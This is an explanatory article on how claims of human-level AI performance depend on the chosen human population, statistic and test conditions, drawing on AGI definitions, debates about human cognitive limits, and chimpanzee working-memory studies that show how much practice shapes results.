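# Benchmarking AI against human ability when human limits are unknown

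## What a claim of human-level performance compares

Researchers and companies often describe an artificial intelligence (AI) system as below, at or above "human level" on some task. They base this description on a comparison between the system's test scores and those of people who took the same test or a similar one. The system's performance is fairly easy to establish, because testers can run it on the test as many times as they like. Human performance is harder to establish, because people differ greatly from one another, improve with practice, teaching and tools, and do some things better in groups. For most tasks, nobody knows how well a person could do in the best circumstances, so the comparison depends heavily on which people took the test and what the tester did with their scores.

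The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks may be exam questions, faulty programs to repair or games to win. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, trace the practice to machine learning, where researchers ran competing methods on the same task to see which did better, a comparison that needs no human score. But a result of 78% means little to an outsider who does not know whether the questions were hard. A human baseline, the scores of a particular group of people on the test, helps by giving the machine's result a point of comparison. Romero and colleagues add that a baseline helps to determine when AI can take over tasks that people perform, and that it informs policy-makers and the public, who have a feel for what people can and cannot do.

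The reference population is the group that a human baseline has to represent. It is rarely the same as the group that took the test. If forty graduate students supply the baseline for a headline about "humans", the reference population is everyone.

### The five parts of a comparison

Every human-level claim has five parts, whether or not the person making it spells them out: a set of tasks, a reference population, a statistic of that population's scores, the test conditions, and an inference from the score to an ability. All but the inference fit into a short formula. Let *s* be the machine's score on the tasks, and let *F* be the distribution of scores that population *P* obtains on those tasks under conditions *C*. The machine is human-level if

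*s* ≥ θ(*F*)

where θ (theta) is a rule that turns the whole spread of human scores into one number. It may be the mean, a percentile (the 90th percentile is the score that nine people in ten do not exceed) or the maximum. A bare statement that a system is "human-level" leaves *P*, *C* and θ open, and whoever fills them in has largely settled the verdict.

Well-known results have compared AI with very different human standards. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, in 1997, the standard was close to the maximum for all chess players. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. That standard was a percentile among people who sit bar exams. For GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the usual standard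 is the mean score of experts in the relevant field. Romero and colleagues report that this is about 70%, compared with 85–88% for the language models they cite. A newspaper could fairly have described any of these results as "AI matches humans", but readers couldn't have told from that whether the AI had beaten the world's best player or the average specialist.

Romero and colleagues object to the average in particular because it hides the spread of human scores and does not separate the difficulty of the problems from the choice of people. A mean of 70% can come from able people answering hard questions or from less able people answering easier ones.

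Conditions include everything about how the test is run, such as the time allowed, the tools, the pay, the chance to practise, the number of attempts and the format of the tasks. In the formula, *C* stands for the conditions under which people are tested. The machine has its own conditions, and if they differ from *C*, the difference may account for the result. A comparison between people and machines, like one between animal species, is "species-fair" if the researcher has equalised such differences or ruled them out as the cause.

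Checking whether *s* is at least θ(*F*) takes only arithmetic, but the further claim that the machine therefore reasons, or understands contracts, as well as a lawyer depends on the test's construct validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

A recent claim illustrates all five parts. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a quoted remark that the model had effectively reached parity with people on ARC-AGI-3. In this benchmark, players explore unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions and must work out the goal themselves. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels. So the population is the people behind that baseline, and the statistic is a median. "Parity with people" here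 means parity with the middle of that group and doesn't cover its best players.

The score depended on the test conditions. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, measured 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that presents the test to a model and passes back its moves. With an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests, the score was 99.9%. ARC Prize cautioned against treating even saturation of ARC-AGI-3 as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI with the breadth of human ability. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them.

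### One machine score, several verdicts

Whether a machine performs at human level depends on which humans it is compared with. In an invented example, a machine scores 78 out of 100 on a test. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, average 70, and experts average 80. The best individual has scored 92, and a team working together has scored 97.

| Standard | Human score | Machine's margin | Verdict on the machine |
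|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of crowd workers | 70 | +8 | Above human level |
| Mean of experts | 80 | −2 | Just below human level |
| Best individual so far | 92 | −14 | Well below human level |
| Team | 97 | −19 | Further below still |

All four verdicts are correct. They answer different questions, and the machine's score is the same in each.

The means also don't show how much scores vary within each group. Suppose both groups' scores follow a bell curve. If the crowd workers' standard deviation is 5 points, their 90th percentile is about 76, and the machine's score of 78 exceeds it. If the standard deviation is 10, the 90th percentile is about 83, and the machine falls short of it, although the crowd workers' average is still 70. If the experts' standard deviation is 6, the machine scores below their average but still beats roughly 37% of them.

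If the crowd workers had a day of practice and their mean rose to 79, the machine would go from above the crowd-worker average to below it without any change to the machine.

If the machine improves to 81, it passes the expert mean. At 93 it passes every individual on record, and someone will call it superhuman, though the team still scores higher. Anyone who uses the word always needs to specify whether they mean better than typical people, than experts, than the best person so far, or than any person could ever be.

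### Records, ceilings and abilities

The 92 in the example is an observed maximum, the best score that any tested or recorded person has achieved. The human ceiling is the best score any person could achieve given ideal practice and conditions. Barring luck in a single sitting, the ceiling is at least 92, and the test's own limit caps it at 100. The scores don't show where in that range it lies, so a machine that scores 93 has beaten the record but may not have passed the ceiling. The top scorer may have prepared for a week or for ten years, and the most gifted person for this task may never have heard of it. The observed maximum can rise as more people try the test, while the ceiling is fixed but usually unknown, and people disagree about how far tools and teaching should count towards it.

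Test scores also measure performance, the behaviour seen on a particular test, while people usually want to know about competence, the underlying ability. A pupil who can do long division but misreads the instructions performs below her competence, and one who has memorised the answer sheet performs above his. The same gap can lead people to credit a machine with an ability it lacks, which is called over-attribution, or to deny it one that it has, which is called under-attribution. Romero and colleagues cite a likely case of over-attribution. Language models seemed to do nearly as well as people on early tests of theory of mind, the capacity to work out what others believe and want, but follow-up work found the apparent skill brittle, which suggested that the models relied on shallow shortcuts. The distinction also applies to human scores. If bored crowd workers average 70 on a test, boredom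 may explain part of the shortfall.

A norm-referenced score compares the test-taker with other people, as "better than 79% of crowd workers" does, while a criterion-referenced score compares the test-taker with a fixed description of the task. Romero and colleagues give the example of short-term memory, measured as how many two-digit numbers a person remembers. That count doesn't depend on who else took the test, but a rank among crowd workers changes when experts join the group. "Human-level" is norm-referenced because θ(*F*) is undefined without human scores.

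Each kind of score has a drawback. Criterion-referenced scales for different abilities share no unit, so nobody can say whether remembering six numbers is more impressive than reaching a given level of logical reasoning. A human baseline applies to only one test, so when a benchmark saturates and its makers replace it with a harder one, the old human scores are of little use and researchers must test people again. Romero and colleagues prefer to combine the two kinds of score, for instance by asking what level of logical reasoning 30% of people can reach and whether a given AI system reaches it.

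Comparative cognition, the scientific study of cognition across species, faced most of these difficulties before AI benchmarks existed. It has to compare humans with creatures that cannot follow spoken instructions, have other bodies and want other things. Its researchers study how an animal succeeds as well as whether it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the example of crows that drop nuts onto roads and retrieve them cracked. The crows may have learned that cars crack nuts, or the habit of dropping nuts from a height may have evolved before there were cars. Seeing a crow succeed does not show which explanation is right, so an experimenter has to test whether approaching cars affect the dropping, while controlling for the time of day, the season and the distance to the nearest nut trees. The field also has evidence that ordinary behaviour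 can be a poor guide to potential. With human help, captive great apes develop tool use, pointing and signing that wild apes do not show. A human baseline from untrained volunteers may similarly underestimate what people can do with training.

### Why the label matters: the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

For several years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on a claim of human-level performance. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and under their agreement it would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the wording over time in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

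This definition leaves most of the five parts of a comparison unspecified. It gives a category of work but doesn't list the tasks. "Humans" could mean the average employee or the best specialist in each trade, and the definition gives no statistic for "outperform". The machine must be "highly autonomous", but there are no conditions for the people, such as whether they may use software or work in teams. The definition also includes no test from which anyone could draw an inference.

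In December 2024, as Willison recounts, the news site The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is a criterion-referenced standard that uses no human scores.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. The announcement contained no standard for the panel to apply, and three weeks later Scientific American asked how the experts would decide that a machine had reached human-level intelligence. The panel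 would have had to choose the tasks, the people, the statistic and the conditions itself, or take them from unpublished terms, and a different choice could have changed when the payments stopped.

The arrangement lasted about six months, until Microsoft (2026) announced amended terms in April 2026. Under these terms, OpenAI's payments run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

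At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed AGI had arrived: "I think we're there." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that OpenAI defined AGI on that occasion as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which omits the reference to work in OpenAI's Charter. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

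## Competing accounts of what humans can do

Anyone who defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, as OpenAI did in September 2026, assumes some view of how much humans can do. Psychologists and philosophers disagreed about that long before language models existed. Some measured fixed limits on how much a person can hold in mind. Some argued that there are ideas humans can never understand, and others denied it. Others hold that part of human ability lies outside the brain, in notebooks, colleagues and inherited knowledge. The meaning of "human-level" depends on which of these views is right.

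### Fixed limits on processing

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller brought together results from two kinds of experiment. In one, people heard a tone from a numbered set and had to give its number. They made almost no mistakes with two or three tones, but many once the set grew beyond about six. Miller measured the limit in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Listeners managed about 2.5 bits per tone, equivalent to telling roughly six tones apart without error (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7). Adding more tones did not raise the figure. In the other kind of experiment, people could repeat about seven items from a list immediately after hearing it.

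Miller concluded that short-term memory holds a roughly constant number of "chunks", familiar units of any size, rather than a fixed number of bits. The letters F, B and I are one chunk to most Americans but three to someone who has never heard of the FBI. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits and a binary digit one, so a memory with a fixed capacity in bits would hold more than three times as many binary digits as decimal ones. People recalled only slightly more binary digits than decimal ones.

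Nelson Cowan argued in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) that seven items is too high an estimate of short-term memory capacity, because people silently rehearse a list and group its items as they listen. When experimenters prevented this, for example by making people repeat an irrelevant word aloud, typical adults held three to five chunks.

If limits like the number of chunks short-term memory can hold define human capacity, "human-level" refers to a quantity that any phone exceeds and that varies little between adults, so it hardly matters who takes the test. But even this well-measured limit doesn't set a maximum test score. Although the number of chunks is nearly fixed, the amount in each chunk grows with practice, and trained people can recall lists of digits many times longer than seven.

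### Bounded understanding

Other accounts concern which ideas a person can have at all. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor called a mind "epistemically bounded" if its organisation restricts the beliefs it can entertain. He thought human minds were almost certainly bounded, because a mind needs some built-in structure to learn anything, and any such structure will favour some hypotheses and put others out of reach. Few people doubt that spiders' minds are bounded in this way, and Fodor saw no good reason to exempt humans.

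The linguist Noam Chomsky had drawn a similar line in *Reflections on Language* (1975) between problems, which human minds are equipped to answer even if nobody has yet, and mysteries, which they are not equipped to answer. He later illustrated the difference with rats, which can learn complicated mazes but not one in which the right path turns at every prime-numbered junction. More trials won't help, because a rat cannot form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky assumed that humans, as animals with a particular biology, have similar limits.

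In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn argued that humans are "cognitively closed" to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, meaning that their ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. People have access to their experiences through introspection and to brains through perception, but neither gives them access to both. He thought theorists could not infer the missing property either, because they build new concepts by analogy with things they observe, and observing brain tissue leads only to further facts about brain tissue.

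Daniel Dennett replied to this argument in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He objected to the comparison with animals because a monkey that cannot understand electrons cannot understand questions about electrons either, whereas people can state the questions they supposedly cannot answer. He also cited Chomsky's own view that a speaker of English can in principle parse an unlimited number of sentences. If anyone could write down the answer to a mystery, it would be a series of sentences, and Dennett asked why people could not understand them.

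Dennett's reply puts the burden of proof on the other side but doesn't refute it. A student can parse every line of a proof and still not follow it, and an explanation might be longer than anyone could read. Long failure to solve a problem doesn't settle whether humans can solve it, either. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, doubt that humans have general intelligence, partly because many ethical, social, economic and political problems remain unsolved after generations of effort. That record is consistent with Chomsky's view, but also with the problems being merely very hard, or with people disagreeing about what would count as a solution.

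If human understanding is bounded, "human-level" refers to the range of questions people can understand. A machine would exceed that level by understanding something that no person could, however long they studied. People might still check its predictions even if they couldn't follow its reasons.

### Open-ended understanding

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He considers the belief that part of the world lies beyond human explanation no better than a belief in the supernatural.

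Part of Deutsch's case rests on the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. He modelled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. He showed that a single "universal" machine can imitate every other machine of this kind, given a description of it. A person can follow the universal machine's rules by hand, so with unlimited paper and time, a person can compute anything a computer can. Deutsch adds that thinking is a form of computation, whether the thinker is a human, an alien or an AI. He concludes that other minds could surpass human ones only in speed and memory, and that people can get more of both by building computers.

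Deutsch's argument has a gap between computing and understanding, because someone can carry out a program line by line without knowing what it is for. Dietrich and colleagues point out that if general intelligence meant the ability to compute any computable function within resource limits, a laptop would qualify. Deutsch agrees that a laptop explains nothing. He thinks people have a further program that creates explanations, though nobody yet knows how it works. His conclusion depends on a claim about that unknown program, which Turing's theorem doesn't establish. The best evidence for the claim is the growth of science, which shows that human understanding reaches very far but not that it is unlimited.

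Time also limits what a person can compute. A person who carried out one step a second, sixteen hours a day for eighty years, would complete about 1.7 billion steps. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, so it looked at that many positions in under nine seconds. We can therefore infer almost nothing about what one person can compute in a lifetime from what people can compute in principle. Deutsch can correctly reply that people now have computers to do the steps for them, but his claim is then about humanity and its tools over centuries. A human baseline normally comes from individuals who have an hour or two and a list of permitted equipment.

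If Deutsch is right, "human-level" refers to a threshold that every normal person has crossed. No higher kind of understanding would exist, so "superhuman" could only mean faster or with more memory.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

In December 2025, two AI researchers disagreed about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". He argued, for example, that people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal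 intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of task it learns from. But he called the brain general in the sense that it is an approximate Turing machine, whose architecture could learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He also used the chess example to support the brain's generality. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, may not play perfectly, but Hassabis found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could play so well, or could have invented chess at all.

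Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the opposing case in full in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an average educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in whatever they choose, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They argue that both are circular, because each defines generality by the range of human activities and then concludes that humans are general. They consider Carlsen good at chess only by human standards, because an ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better. They answer the argument about Turing machines by saying that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible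 problems".

A rough calculation supports that last point. A rule that gives a yes or no answer to every possible pattern of 60 on–off switches has to cover about 10^18 patterns, so writing out an arbitrary rule takes about 10^18 bits. If a brain has 10^14 connections between neurons and each one stores as much as ten bits, the brain can store 10^15 bits, a thousandth of what it would need. A person therefore could not learn almost all such rules, but almost all of them are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. The calculation shows that humans are not universal, which Hassabis had already granted, but not that they are narrow within the range of tasks that anyone cares about.

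Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI. Such a system can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure this intelligence by how fast a system acquires new skills, and they object to tying benchmarks to human baselines. But their definition still needs those baselines, because nobody can tell whether a system exceeds humans at a task without knowing how well humans do it. The paper also leaves open which tasks count as useful.

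*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, takes a middle position. It accepts that human intelligence is not universal and that people can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of a game. But it holds that generality comes in degrees, and that people have far more of it than Deep Blue did. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* measures generality separately from capability, based on how an agent's successes are distributed over tasks of different difficulty. It applies both measures to humans, other animals and AI systems, and finds that very specialised agents can be highly capable and very general agents can have low capability. By that distinction, LeCun's chess example shows that human capability at one task is low compared with a machine's,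 but not how evenly people cope with tasks of equal difficulty.

For LeCun, "human-level" describes an uneven set of skills, strong where survival depended on them and weak elsewhere, while for Hassabis it refers to what a brain could learn, which no list of current skills captures.

### Ability outside the head

Hassabis credits people with inventing chess and the 747, but no one produced either with an unaided brain. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that thinking can take place partly outside the head. In their best-known example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps everything he learns in a notebook, looks up the address and goes too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga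 believed it before she thought about it. Their principle is that something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job that people would readily call thinking had it happened in the head.

They also cite measurements from the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button. Imagining the same turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Players who use the button to find out whether a shape will fit solve the problem faster than they could in their heads.

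Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a notebook can help someone think without being part of the thinking. Test designers must decide whether participants may use tools such as Otto's notebook, but they can do so without resolving that dispute. Dietrich and colleagues observe that people almost always work with some "other intelligence", which may be a piece of paper, a smartphone or a colleague. A baseline that excludes all of these measures people in conditions in which they seldom work. But if the permitted tools include an AI system, the benchmark compares AI with people who are using AI.

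Much of what people can do also comes from earlier generations. In *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999), Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares humans with other apes, describes a "ratchet effect" in which people learn what their predecessors worked out, add to it and pass it on. Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for generations, because the explorers did not know how to find and prepare food there. Many seventeen-year-olds can now do calculus, which nobody could do in 1600, even though human brains are much the same as they were then.

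The ceiling on human ability is fixed only for a given stock of knowledge and tools, and it rises when somebody invents a better notation or method. On this account, "human-level" has to refer to people with specified equipment, education and perhaps teammates, at a particular date.

### General over which tasks?

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, explicitly treated generality as relative in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a given scope of tasks, which can't be measured unless the scope is stated. The definition takes into account what the system started with, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differed from the old. Human intelligence, in a phrase that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, is "only 'general' in a limited sense". They call that a contradiction in terms, but "general"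 is often a relative word, as in a general hospital, which treats a wide range of human patients but not animals.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives the point a mathematical form. He writes the claim that a system is an AGI as

AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, Π, *B*)

where *A* is the system, *T* the family of tasks, *μ* the probability with which each task comes up, Π the measure of performance, and *B* the budget of computation, memory, examples, time and tools. If any of these is missing, he argues, the claim has no definite meaning. His first theorem says that the same system can qualify under one choice of *μ* and fail under another. The proof is short. Take two tasks, one of which the system does better than the other, and set the pass mark between the two scores. The system passes a test made up only of the better task and fails a test made up only of the worse one. The same reasoning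 applies to people, who would pass a test of recognising faces and fail one of multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads.

A second theorem shows that a system can lose its status as an AGI when the mix of tasks changes. The size of the change needed depends on how far the system was below the failure limit. Majumdar describes the theorem as showing that arbitrarily small changes can be enough, which is more than it proves. Suppose a system may fail 10 tasks in 100 and fails 4. It keeps its status until someone replaces at least seven of the tasks it passes with tasks it fails. In practice the margin can be small. George (2017), in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a program that played the video game Breakout at a reported human level. Changing the brightness of the screen made the program play much worse, though it made no difference to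 people.

Majumdar also argues that "human" is a poorly defined standard of comparison. People differ in culture, upbringing, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way of combining abilities into one figure, and no fixed limit on resources. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. This objection is sound when the phrase is used alone, but much weaker when a comparison specifies its population, tasks and conditions.

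Companies' published definitions are rarely this detailed. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) quote Google's definition of AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Like the definition in OpenAI's Charter, it doesn't specify which humans, and Fletcher and Khan add that AI is sometimes compared with humanity as a whole. They conclude that human-level intelligence is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold". They also point out that Google's search engine has recalled more facts than any person for at least a decade, but nobody has called it an AGI.

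### Common ground, and what evidence could settle

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise, and Deutsch accepts that people have limited speed and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues say humans can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Nobody in these debates thinks that one person without tools could learn to do everything in a lifetime, and nobody expresses human capacity as a single number.

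Experiments could settle some of the remaining disagreement. George suggests that cognitive science and neuroscience can help separate the limits of the brain's hardware from the limits of its methods of learning and reasoning. LeCun attributes weak human chess to hardware, and a tester could check this by giving strong players days for each move and a board for trying out variations. If shortage of memory is the main problem, much of the gap between these players and a chess program should close. Researchers can also measure how specialised people are by comparing how evenly they perform across tasks of similar difficulty, including tasks unlike anything in human evolution.

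It is easier to show that people can understand something than to show that they never could. A good explanation of consciousness would prove McGinn wrong, but he could still be wrong even if nobody found one for another century. A machine could in principle provide stronger evidence for his view by producing a theory that made correct predictions but that nobody could understand, however much they were taught. Deutsch could still reply that the teaching had been poor or too short.

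Other disagreements are about words or purposes. No experiment will show whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind, or whether a creature that learns many things but not everything should be called general. Testers will also differ on which tasks matter enough to include in a test, depending on what they want to know.

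## Practice, and the chimpanzee that beat untrained students

People get better at nearly all tasks with practice. But most human baselines come from people who are seeing the test for the first time, even when the animal or machine they are compared with has trained on it for weeks. In the best-known case, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu outscored university students at remembering where numerals had appeared on a screen.

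### Ayumu and the nine students

Ayumu lived at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute with his mother, Ai, the first chimpanzee to label sets of objects with Arabic numerals. In 2004, when Ayumu and two other young chimpanzees were four, researchers began teaching them and their mothers to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a touchscreen. About a year later they added a "masking task". As soon as the animal touched the lowest numeral, white squares covered the rest. The animal then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. It could study the screen for as long as it liked before the first touch.

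Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, removed that freedom with a "limited-hold" task. Five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before squares covered them. The longest duration matched the average time before the first touch in the five-numeral masking task. The shortest leaves no time to look around the screen. Someone who guessed the order would be right once in 120 trials on average.

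They tested Ai, Ayumu and nine university students. At 210 milliseconds, Ayumu got about 79% of trials right, while the students and Ai scored between 20% and 40%. The students did worse as the display time shortened, but Ayumu's accuracy barely changed. The gap between him and the students was statistically significant at 430 and 210 milliseconds, and the paper reports no such gap at 650. Ai did worse than the average student.

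Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have an "extraordinary" working memory for numerals, better than that of adult humans. Working memory holds the information a person or animal is using at the moment. The researchers compared Ayumu's skill to eidetic imagery, the ability of some children to keep a detailed picture in mind after it is gone.

The paper describes the conditions for the two species as "exactly identical", but although the equipment and procedure were the same, the chimpanzees had more practice. Each chimpanzee completed ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student completed one. The extra sessions explain little by themselves, because Ayumu's accuracy held up at short durations from his first session. His earlier training on the masking task matters more, because that task exercises much the same skill. According to the psychology blog cogsci.nl, the paper's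 supplementary data show that he did four practice sessions a day, five or six days a week. If those sessions also had 50 trials each, Ayumu did at least 1,000 trials a week, compared with a student's total of 50.

The students had an advantage too, because they had been reading numerals since early childhood, but knowing the order of numerals doesn't teach anyone to take in five positions at a glance.

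### Training people on the same task

In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (2009), Silberberg and Kearns gave two people practice on the limited-hold task, and their accuracy rose to about 79%, matching Ayumu's. In *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?* (2010), Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson also trained two university students, who became substantially more accurate than Ayumu. Cook and Wilson concluded there was no evidence that chimpanzees have a superior or different kind of spatial memory.

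One trained person who can remember five briefly glimpsed numerals as reliably as Ayumu is enough to refute the claim that human memory can't do this. But we can infer little from four trained people across two studies about how many others could reach that level, or how quickly.

In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan looked for such people in larger numbers by turning the task into an online game. About 170 people played roughly 16,500 trials in a month. On average, they did slightly better than the 2007 students and clearly worse than Ayumu, but 66 players came within 5% of his score on five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds or less.

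That number probably overstates the players' ability. Roberts and Quillinan chose the 66 from players who got more than 75% of their five-numeral trials right, so they selected people partly for the result they were looking for. Half of all players completed 24 trials or fewer, and a short lucky run can produce a high percentage. The game was also easier than the original because its numerals always ran from 1 without gaps, so a player who had located 1 to 4 knew that the remaining square was 5.

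The same data do show that players with more practice did better. In a statistical model that allowed for the number of numerals and the display time, every 1,000 earlier trials were associated with a rise of about 11 percentage points in the proportion of numerals a player got right. Some of this may be because people who are good at a game are less likely to give up.

### What remains in dispute

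Matsuzawa did not accept that practice explained the result. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) describes him holding up a journal that reported the trained humans' scores and saying, "Really, I cannot believe this." The scientists had good reason to train themselves to beat a chimpanzee, although the broadcaster's writer wondered why they would bother. The 2007 paper made a claim about the memory capacity of two species, and beginners' scores can't establish the capacity of either.

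Later comparisons used longer lists. Roberts and Quillinan cite a 2009 report by Matsuzawa that chimpanzees got 80% of trials right with eight numerals at 210 milliseconds. Nobody in the online game came close. Players attempted nine numerals at this speed 2,347 times and succeeded 75 times, or 3%. The best player at that level succeeded in 18% of 174 trials. Roberts and Quillinan concluded that humans can do better than the 2007 paper suggested but that chimpanzees are still ahead. But 174 trials is less than a day of Ayumu's training, so the difference in practice weakens this comparison as it did the first.

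Matsuzawa (2021), in *Primate Memory*, replies that his group let people repeat the memory test many times. They improved, but none matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy on the masking task with nine numerals. If they practised as much as Ayumu did, that is the right kind of evidence. But the essay supports the claim only with a reference to video footage and doesn't say how many people trained or for how long. The masking task also lets players decide how long to study the screen, and Matsuzawa writes that people typically need ten to twenty seconds to memorise nine positions. People may be able to match Ayumu's accuracy by taking longer, in which case his advantage is speed.

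Matsuzawa also proposes, based on this difference, that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had a chimpanzee-like working memory, which humans lost as they gained language. Roberts and Quillinan tested his related idea that the meanings people attach to numerals hinder them at the task. When they replaced the numerals with arrows, colours and arbitrary shapes, players did worse. That could be because the new symbols were unfamiliar, so the test isn't decisive. But the evolutionary theory depends on the difference remaining after both species have practised, and with five numerals it disappeared once humans had trained.

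Other research on ape memory gives quite different estimates. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2021) reviewed experiments and observations and estimated that chimpanzees can hold two items in working memory, plus or minus one. They compare this with Miller's estimate of seven, plus or minus two, for humans, and place chimpanzees at about the level of a four- or five-year-old child. Read first inferred the estimate of two from how chimpanzees crack nuts.

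In 2019, Christoph Völter and colleagues published a study that avoided long training. Thirteen zoo chimpanzees searched for food in a set of containers and had to remember which they had already visited, with 15 seconds between choices. The best of them remembered at least four earlier choices, and one young animal more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*. In the University of St Andrews' *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, Völter compares their performance with that of seven-year-old children. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours* adds that the chimpanzees, unlike humans, did not use search strategies. Someone who opens the containers from left to right needs to remember only the last one, so a human can score well on this task with very little memory.

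Recalling five positions after a glimpse makes different demands than keeping track of visited boxes for several minutes, and an animal could be excellent at one and ordinary at the other.

Matsuzawa's later work shows that unequal practice isn't always a fault. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) taught six chimpanzees to order numerals up to 19 over three years and eight months. One, Pal, came to the test booth with her mother on 498 days. At four to six sessions of 50 trials a day, that is roughly 100,000 to 150,000 trials. The six human participants received no special training because the stated purpose was to test people new to the task. They did only the version that required no memory.

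The main finding was that both species had more trouble with two-digit numerals than with one-digit ones. This comparison is within each species, so the difference in training weakens it much less than it would weaken a claim about which species is better.

### From seven digits to seventy-nine

Practice can raise a score far beyond what looks like a natural limit. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), by K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, describes an undergraduate, S.F., whose memory was average when he began. An experimenter read him random digits at one per second, and he repeated them in order. If he got a list right, the next was one digit longer, and if he got it wrong, the next was one digit shorter. He practised for about an hour a day, three to five days a week, for more than a year and a half. Over some 230 hours, the number of digits he could repeat rose from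 7 to 79.

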